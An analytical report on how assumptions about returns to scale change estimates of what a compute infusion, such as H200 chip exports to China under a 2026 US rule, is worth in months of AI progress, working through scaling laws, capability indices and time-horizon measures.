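# How assumed returns to scale change the capability value of a compute infusion

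## How extra compute is converted into months of progress

Compute is computing power, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform when a developer builds or runs an AI model. Developers seldom have as much as they want, and some have far less than others, because chips are expensive, chip factories have long backlogs of orders and governments restrict sales. A compute infusion is a sudden rise in the compute a developer can use. Its size is a multiple, m, so a developer whose usable compute triples has received an infusion of m = 3. An infusion can happen when a government loosens its export rules or lifts a cap, a new cluster of chips comes online, or one company rents capacity from another. Anthropic and Google rent capacity from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

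Analysts often express the value of a compute infusion in months of progress, meaning the time that the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date) would need, at its current pace, to make the capability gain that the infusion produces. The unit is popular because half a year means far more to a legislator than six points on a benchmark, and because export controls are a policy of delay, so people already argue about them in units of time. Analysts can't observe the months directly, so they calculate them using an assumption about how capability responds to compute. A different assumption can give a different number of months for the same chips.

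### The H200 rule as an example of size

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the restrictions for one class of chip. The best known chip in that class is Nvidia's H200, which was released in 2024 and has since been superseded. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Exporters must certify, among other things, that US customers will face no delay and that an independent US laboratory will test the chips. The policy limits the size of the infusion by capping a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

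Outsiders must estimate Nvidia's US sales, so their figures for the cap differ a little. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, estimates around 1 million H200s. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), gives a range of 787,000 to 1 million. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, and *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), both estimate just under 900,000. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) gives a much higher figure of as many as 2 million. That would be consistent with the other estimates if it includes the older H100, since McGuire thinks the same ratio might allow another million of those.

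McGuire estimates that a million H200s would raise the amount of compute China installs in 2026 by 250% compared with relying on domestic chips alone, which gives a multiplier of m = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. IAPS's similar figure, "over 250 percent", must also describe one year's additions, although IAPS applies it to China's "total processing power", which a reader could easily take to mean every chip in the country. If 890,000 chips were 250% of that total, the total would be only 356,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users can reach about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including what they rent through the cloud. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as roughly one because the two chips have the same logic die and differ in memory, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*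 (2025) explains. Measured against the stock, a million H200s give m = (2.8 + 1.0) / 2.8, or about 1.36.

| Estimate | H200s allowed | Base of the comparison | Multiple m |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | about 1 million | domestic chips installed in 2026 | 3.5 |
| IFP | up to 1 million, about four times domestic output | domestic output in 2026 | about 5 |
| CNAS | almost 900,000, over twice domestic output | domestic output in 2026 | over 3 |
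| Calculated from ChinaTalk | 1 million | all compute within reach | 1.36 (1.2 to 1.6 over the 90% range) |

Chips last for several years, so the stock is the better base for estimating what a country can do at a given moment, while the yearly figure better shows how fast it is catching up. Putting 3.5 into a formula meant for 1.36 overstates the gain about fourfold if each tenfold rise in compute adds the same amount of capability. If returns follow some other curve, the error may be larger, smaller or nil.

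So far, the infusion mostly hasn't happened. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, described deliveries as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first licensed deliveries followed in August. By then Beijing was the obstacle, because it wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each buyer's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

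On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products (the H200's generation) to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At $27,000 a chip, the price that IFP cites for Chinese orders, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s, which would add 3% to ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so the two reports are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia still owns most of the chips there. Either way, the rule helps estimate how large an infusion could be, but it does not yet provide a test of an infusion's effects.

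### From a country's chips to one training run

Individual companies train models, so a country's stock of chips is a poor guide to the compute used in any one training run. Even the richest laboratories hold a minority of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, out of a world total of very roughly 20 million. Ownership figures can also mislead because companies can rent chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes how a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. The US government has been closing that route, most recently with a November rule on sales to third-party data centres (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A firm that gains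 H200s but loses rented chips may therefore receive a much smaller infusion than the shipping figures imply.

AI companies use compute mainly for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. In RL, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Inference is running the finished model. Some inference compute increases capability, because a model can solve harder problems when it generates a long chain of reasoning or makes many attempts, but much of it only serves more people. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s would in theory let the Chinese developer DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, which would be a major commercial success but would not make the model more capable.

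Experiments also take a large share of compute. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of research compute spending at all three. The rest went to work such as smaller-scale trial runs and generating synthetic training data.

Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for its main training run. It receives 60,000 more, so m = 3 for the company as a whole. If it keeps the old proportions, the run gets 30,000 chips and m = 3 for the run as well. If it puts every new chip into the run, the run has 70,000 and m = 7. If it uses the new chips to serve customers, m = 1 for the run and the new chips don't improve the next model. These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of a shipment alone isn't enough to determine m for the training run.

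The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and by how long they work, so a developer short of chips can train for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier developers' runs have already been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs beyond about nine months are not worthwhile, which limits how far extra time can make up for a lack of chips. A developer that receives an infusion may prefer to finish the same run in a third of the time. From here on, m refers to the compute that goes into training a model, unless the text names another kind.

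### How analysts measure the gain

Scaling laws are the empirical basis for linking compute to performance. When researchers train larger models on more data with more compute, the models' error at predicting text falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. The laws do not by themselves give the rate at which lower error turns into better programming or mathematics, and much of the disagreement over returns to scale is about that rate.

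Algorithms improve alongside physical compute, and effective compute accounts for both. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute. An infusion of chips raises only physical compute.

One of the two common measures of capability is an index that fits a single scale to many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines 41. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models tested on several benchmarks, and it rates a model higher for doing well on the harder ones. Benchmarks are combined because any single one eventually saturates, meaning that all good models score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish them.

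The other measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts usually work with their logarithm and count progress in doublings.

### The conversion formula

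Dividing a compute infusion by annual chip production expresses it in years without assuming a returns curve. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* equates 900,000 H200-equivalents with about two years of Chinese chip production, though the production range it cites, 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year, allows anything from 1.5 to 4 years. IAPS rightly describes this as a jump in China's "efforts to accumulate compute", which is not the same as two years of AI progress. Converting the chips into progress also requires estimates of how much capability they add and how fast frontier capability improves.

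Let f(C) be the capability a developer reaches with training compute C, its algorithms held fixed. An infusion takes it from its starting level, C₀, to m × C₀. The gain is f(m × C₀) − f(C₀), in whatever units the index uses. Let g be the frontier pace, the number of those units that the frontier gains per year from all causes, better algorithms included. Dividing the gain by g gives years, and so

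months = 12 × [f(m × C₀) − f(C₀)] / g

This much is a definition. To get a number out of it an analyst has to choose f, and the usual choice is a straight line against the logarithm of compute: f(C) = a + k × ln(C). Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is a constant and k is the slope, the capability units gained per unit of ln(C). (To get k from a slope quoted per tenfold rise, divide by 2.303.) The gain becomes k × ln(m × C₀) − k × ln(C₀). Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the starting level drops out and leaves k × ln(m):

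months = 12 × k × ln(m) / g

The units of the index also cancel, because k and g share them, so only the ratio k/g matters. The next section covers its measured value. If, for illustration, k is 5 points and g is 10 points a year, k/g is 0.5 years. An infusion of 3× is then worth 12 × 0.5 × 1.099 = 6.6 months, and one of 10× is worth 12 × 0.5 × 2.303 = 13.8 months.

We can put an upper limit on k/g without measuring k or g. IFP reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the straight-line assumption, that growth alone adds k × ln(5) units a year. If compute is still growing at that rate and the other causes of progress do not subtract from the total, g must be at least k × ln(5), so k/g is at most 1 / ln(5), or about 0.62 years. Any contribution from algorithms raises g and so lowers k/g.

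| Infusion | ln(m) | Months if k/g = 0.5 | Upper limit, if frontier compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36× (a million H200s against China's stock) | 0.31 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 3.5× (a million H200s against one year's domestic chips) | 1.25 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 13.8 | 17.2 |

The two H200 rows describe the same chips, and the fourfold difference between them comes entirely from the choice of base.

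From here on, this report uses compute infusions of 3× and 10× as test cases. Developers do see increases of 3×. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Increases of 10× are rarer, but policies under discussion could produce them. McGuire calculates that extending the 50% ratio to Nvidia's newer GB300 chips could raise the compute China installs in 2027 by over 1,000% (more than 11×). The American compute stock is also currently about 10 times the Chinese stock, with AI Frontiers putting the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

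The gain in months is a one-time gain. A developer that gains 6.6 months moves that much closer to the frontier, and then has to match the frontier's pace to keep the gap from widening again. If the frontier speeds up, g rises and the same infusion yields fewer months.

### The assumption inside the formula

The short version of the formula looks like a neutral piece of bookkeeping, but it contains a claim about the world, namely that f is a straight line in ln(C). Under that claim a 10× infusion is always worth 2.1 times as much as a 3× one (2.303 / 1.099), and a laboratory with very little compute gains as much from tripling it as a rich laboratory does. Neither has to be true. Four assumptions are in use:

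- Log-linear returns: each tenfold rise in compute adds the same amount of capability, and the short formula holds as it stands.
- Saturating returns: each tenfold rise adds less than the one before, towards a ceiling. The starting level C₀ no longer drops out, and 10× is worth less than 2.1 times as much as 3×.
- Threshold returns: capability stays flat over a range of compute and then rises sharply. An infusion may buy almost nothing or a great deal, depending on whether it carries the developer across the rise.
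- Unequal returns: RL and inference compute pay less per unit than pretraining. This one can hold together with any shape of curve. It needs one more quantity, the relative exponent, which is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of pretraining that one order of magnitude of another kind of compute is worth. With a relative exponent of 0.5, a 10× infusion of RL compute counts as only 3.2× of pretraining, and under log-linear returns the 13.8 months in the illustration fall to 6.9.

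## The case that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute

Evidence supports the log-linear assumption, which analysts like partly because it keeps the arithmetic short. Capability has tracked the logarithm of compute fairly closely on two measures and in models from more than one developer. The same research provides values for the slope k and the frontier pace g, which are needed to calculate months of progress.

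### One scale for 38 benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, each model was tested on only about seven benchmarks, so most pairs of models had few in common. But models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so the researchers could also place models tested on only one of them on the same scale.

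The fit gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and close to 100% when its capability is far higher. The researchers searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced all the scores together. Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't affect the fit, so they fixed one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and steepness 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65.

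When Ho and colleagues plotted their capability estimates against the logarithm of training compute, the models lay roughly along a straight line. The fit that produced those estimates used no information about models' release dates or training compute, so the line did not come from assuming a link between compute and capability.

A single capability index can't describe everything a model does. Claude models, for instance, scored higher on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a benchmark that involves images. If a developer spends a compute infusion mostly on programming data, programming ability might therefore improve more than the index would show.

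### Estimating the slope and the frontier pace

Fitting a single line through all the models would give a poor estimate of k. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate would include some of the gains from algorithms. Ho and colleagues fitted such a line and got 0.22, which they expect to be too high.

Their preferred method compares models within a family, meaning several sizes of model that one developer trained with the same recipe. Algorithms and data then stay the same while compute varies. For each family they fitted

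C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They had enough data for three generations of Llama, Meta's series of openly released models. The slopes were 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168. At that average, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.303 = 0.387 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

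Llama 3.1's slope stands out, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. They were more suspicious of it than of the others but had no strong reason to drop it. In an appendix, they also included distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs. This added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15, and brought the average slope to 0.1625.

The estimate of g comes from a line fitted through the models that set a new record on release. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Refitting the scale on random subsets of the benchmarks barely changed the estimate, but adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered it to 0.42.

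The average also combines a slower period with a faster one. A fit that allows one change in the rate places it in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. That result alone would be weak evidence, because the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

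We can roughly check whether k and g are consistent. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone raised frontier capability by 0.297 units a year, which leaves 0.55 − 0.297 = 0.253 units to come from compute. With k at 0.168, training compute would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.253 / 0.168), or 4.5, each year to produce that gain. IFP puts the actual growth at about fivefold a year.

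### A second test with time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed the time-horizon measure. If returns are log-linear on this measure, every tenfold rise in compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, so a plot of log time horizon against log compute is a straight line.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. (Their forecasts depend on a separate model of how research compute produces better algorithms, which the family test doesn't need.)

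In the fit, each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope. Across 30 data points, that slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906). An R² of 1 would require perfectly straight and parallel lines. Whether the lines are parallel matters for compute infusions because an analyst who applies a slope from Meta's models to another developer assumes that both get similar returns from extra compute, as Meta and Alibaba apparently did.

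However, the lines levelled off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this happened because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same body of text, so the extra compute went entirely into making the model larger. A developer usually does better by increasing model size and training text together. To adjust for this, the researchers calculated the least compute that a well-balanced training run would need to match each model's error at predicting text. With the adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949.

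Some of the curvature remained. A curve that was free to flatten did so, and reached a fit of 0.972. A more flexible curve will always fit at least as well as a line, so the small improvement is only weak evidence of diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues regard the test as broadly consistent with a constant slope but not decisive, since it covers only two families.

The estimated slope of log time horizon against log compute is 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, which is about 1.5 doublings. A 3× infusion gives 0.72 of a doubling.

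The index gives a similar estimate. Ho and colleagues found that a one-unit rise on their scale corresponds to a rise of 3.69 in the natural logarithm of the time horizon. A gain of 0.387 units would therefore multiply the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.387), or 4.2, which is 2.1 doublings. The two estimates differ by about a third, which is tolerable given how little data each uses.

### What infusions of 3× and 10× are worth

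With k at 0.168 and g at 0.55, the formula gives:

- For 10×: 12 × 0.168 × 2.303 / 0.55 = 8.4 months.
- For 3×: 12 × 0.168 × 1.099 / 0.55 = 4.0 months.

Under log-linear returns, the baseline value of k/g is 0.31 years, about half the theoretical upper limit of 0.62. At that value, a million H200s would be worth about 1.1 months when measured against all the compute within China's reach (m = 1.36).

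Neither input is precise, so it helps to change them one at a time and then together.

| Slope k | Frontier pace g (units a year) | 3× infusion, months | 10× infusion, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.168 (average) | 0.55 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 0.55 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.55 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.168 | 0.45 (low end of the interval) | 4.9 | 10.3 |
| 0.168 | 0.689 (after April 2024) | 3.2 | 6.7 |
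| 0.12 | 0.689 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 5.9 | 12.3 |

So even if returns are log-linear, 8.4 months should be treated as the middle of a wide range. Choosing between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as the model family changes the value of a 10× infusion by four months.

An analyst can also check the baseline without using a capability index. Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. The frontier's effective compute then grows 15× a year. If a unit of effective compute is worth the same whether it comes from chips or from algorithms, a 10× infusion is worth however long the frontier takes to multiply its effective compute by ten:

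12 × ln(10) / ln(15) = 12 × 2.303 / 2.708 = 10.2 months

A 3× infusion is worth 4.9 months. This value and the one for a 10× infusion are both somewhat above the baseline, mostly because of the efficiency figure. Using Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5× a year lowers the value of a 10× infusion to 9.7 months, and using Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6× a year lowers it to 8.1. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from 1× to 50×, because a small change in k greatly changes the efficiency they infer from it. The input-side check can therefore catch a baseline that is wildly wrong, but it can't determine whether the right number is 8 months or 10.

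### A faster frontier makes an infusion worth fewer months

The frontier's acceleration has lowered the value of an infusion, measured in months, and more recent figures for g show by how much. These figures are in points on the published Epoch Capabilities Index, a stretched version of the original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 1.81 on the original scale and 130 on the published one, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one original unit is about 20 / 0.84 = 23.8 points. A slope of 0.168 becomes 4.0 points, and a 10× infusion adds 9.2 points. The conversion is approximate because the scores shift a little whenever new benchmark results come in.

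Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its later fit, with data into the summer of 2026, gives a pace of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Time horizons have also been growing faster. They doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the 1.5 doublings from a 10× infusion equal about 5.4 months of progress.

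| Measure and frontier pace | 3× infusion, months | 10× infusion, months |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 8 points a year (before April 2024) | 6.6 | 13.8 |
| Index, 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Time horizon doubling every 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| Time horizon doubling every 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2.6 | 5.4 |

The value of an infusion has roughly halved on both measures. The current rows still differ, at 7.9 months and 5.4, because the slopes differ. The index implies 2.1 doublings of the time horizon from a 10× infusion, and the family test implies 1.5. The frontier is moving at nearly the same rate on both measures. By the link that Ho and colleagues found between them, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon every 3.8 months, very close to METR's figure.

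METR's estimate of the doubling time treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some tasks have few successful human attempts and some have none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mostly good news for valuing an infusion, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor has no effect on the doubling time. The true doubling time could still be different if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

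A more basic objection is that benchmarks may exaggerate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios stayed constant over time, a compute infusion would still be worth the same number of months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies, and slower growth would make an infusion worth more months.

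Progress may also be uneven across subjects. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Its fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

An infusion would buy more months in real work or in slow-moving subjects if extra compute helped just as much there, but nobody seems to have measured k separately for them. If both k and g are half as large, the number of months doesn't change.

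### Whether a slope from older models still applies

The weakest part of the baseline is the age of k, which comes from Llama models that Meta trained in 2023 and 2024, mostly through pretraining and with little RL. The current value of g comes from reasoning models trained with a lot of RL. Dividing one by the other is valid only if the slope has stayed about the same.

A 10× infusion may still be worth 8.4 months at the faster pace of 0.689. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise b, which lifts the whole line by an equal amount. But better algorithms could also raise k, making the line steeper, so that extra compute adds more capability than it used to. They lacked the data to test this. To keep the infusion worth 8.4 months, k would only have to rise from 0.168 to 0.21, just above the Llama 2 estimate.

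Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. If Lewis is right, the straightness of a line partly reflects the choice of index, because stretching one part of the scale would bend the line. The ratio k/g is less affected, since stretching the part of the scale where both numbers were measured changes both by the same proportion. But most of the Llama models score between 95 and 130 points on Epoch AI's index, while the frontier since September 2024 has moved from about 137 points to more than 162, so a distortion that affects one range more than the other would not cancel out of the ratio.

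Time horizons have a known distortion of this kind. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the conversion from Ho and colleagues, the largest Llama 3.1 model has a time horizon of about 7 minutes, which is within the easier range. A slope fitted partly to such models may overstate how much extra compute lengthens time horizons at today's frontier, where they run to many hours, and if so, 5.4 months is too high.

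The natural remedy is to measure k again on newer model families. This is hard because developers of frontier models seldom disclose their training compute, but the scores Epoch AI publishes allow a rough estimate. If we assume that every model in a family trained on the same amount of text, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Qwen 3.5 activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so we count only the active ones.

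| Family and release year | Parameters, smallest to largest | Index points per 10× compute | Same, between the two largest sizes used | Months for 10× at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 to 70 billion | 15.2 | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 to 405 billion | 8.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) | 1.5 to 32 billion | 12.7 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 (2026) | 3 to 17 billion active | 4.3 | only two sizes | 3.7 |

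(The Llama 2 row skips the 34-billion model, which scores slightly below the 13-billion one. The Qwen2.5-Coder row leaves out the smallest model, whose score is very uncertain.)

The baseline of 9.2 points per tenfold rise falls in the middle of these estimates. In all three older families, the gain between the largest sizes is smaller than the gain over the whole range, the same levelling that Whitfill and colleagues saw. Part of this levelling probably has the same cause, because the calculation assumes that the extra compute went into larger models and no extra text. A developer that receives an infusion can use it for both, so its returns could diminish less than these families suggest.

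Qwen 3.5 is the only recent family in the table, and its slope is less than half the baseline. Returns may have fallen, or distillation may have flattened the slope, because a small model that learns from a larger one in its family ends up closer to it in capability than its own training compute would explain. The scores are too uncertain to tell. The two models' 90% confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the extremes of those intervals allow anything from no gain to 9.6 points per tenfold rise in compute, which includes the baseline.

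## The case that returns flatten towards a ceiling

The log-linear case depends on scales built from benchmark scores, but researchers who measure how well models predict text find diminishing returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use "meek" to describe models trained on a small, fixed budget. They conclude from these diminishing returns that, at high levels of compute, adding more improves models so little that even a developer whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have only a slight advantage over a developer of meek models.

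### The loss law

A language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Gundlach and colleagues use a version of the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which DeepMind researchers first published in 2022:

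L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of compute can get below. It exists because human text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. The other term is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove.

Multiplying compute C by 10 multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70. Each tenfold rise therefore removes 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gain gets smaller each time.

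| Starting compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Cut from a 3× infusion | Cut from a 10× infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.155)). A 10× infusion cuts loss twice as much for a developer at 10^24 FLOP as for one at 10^26. At any starting level, a 10× infusion cuts loss 1.9 times as much as a 3× infusion, slightly less than the 2.1 times expected under log-linear returns.

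Evidence from language models supports including a floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small models in the Pythia family and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. A power law without a floor put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on a word-prediction test from 22% to 6%, or to 10% for models trained on text with the duplicates removed.

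The exact numbers are less certain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when researchers based them on small models. The floor also depends on the test text and how the model splits it into tokens, so a loss of 1.7 on one test can't be compared with 0.8 on another.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 per model. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, which is the historical fivefold yearly growth in training compute divided by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware. Both benefit from the better hardware and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient each year.

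The fixed-budget developer's effective compute thus grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and its rival's by 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times. If R is the reducible loss at the start, the gap after t years is

gap = R × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

The gap peaks when its rate of change is zero, which happens when both developers are reducing their loss equally fast:

ln(3.92) × 3.92^(−0.155t) = ln(14) × 14^(−0.155t)

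Collecting the terms in t on one side gives 3.57^(0.155t) = ln(14) / ln(3.92) = 1.93. Taking logarithms then gives

t = ln(1.93) / (0.155 × ln(3.57)) = 0.658 / 0.197 = 3.3 years

| Years | Ratio of spending | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.34 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
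| 10 | 336,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The fixed-budget developer removes 19% of its reducible loss each year and its rival removes 34%. The rival pulls ahead at first, but it soon has so little reducible loss left that its 34% is a smaller reduction than the fixed-budget developer's 19%, and the gap narrows. After ten years, the rival is spending 336,000 times as much as the fixed-budget developer, and its advantage is less than half of what it was at its peak.

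The formula puts the gap's peak about 3.3 years after the fixed budget was last enough to train a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues date that to 2017 for $1,000, so the gap would have peaked around 2020. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak would come in the early to mid-2020s. The date is sensitive to the exponent. With 0.057, from an influential 2020 study, the peak would come after about nine years.

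The result also requires that algorithms spread freely. If the fixed-budget developer got only the hardware improvements, its effective compute would grow 1.4-fold a year, and the gap would peak after 5.8 years, at 0.55 instead of 0.20. Much of the convergence in this model therefore comes from the fixed-budget developer receiving the richer developer's methods for free, and the rest comes from the shrinking returns to compute.

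### From loss to test scores

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but a buyer of chips wants to know what the model can do. There is some reason to use loss as a proxy for capability. In experiments on small models, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks, whether they had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases.

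Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. They fit an S-shaped curve:

score = A / (1 + e^(−k × (L − x₀))) + b

A, k, x₀ and b are constants chosen to match the data. In this version, the two developers start with similar scores, the richer one pulls far ahead, and the scores then converge near the top of the curve.

They extend this to tasks with several steps by raising the score to the power p, where p is the number of steps that must all go right. More steps make the rich developer's advantage last longer but lower its peak. The peak is lower because no model in their data scored above 80%, which limits the score on a five-step task to 0.8^5, or 33%. Without that ceiling, extra steps can widen the gap. Models that get 90% and 95% of single steps right are 5 points apart, but on five-step tasks they score 59%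 and 77%, a gap of 18 points.

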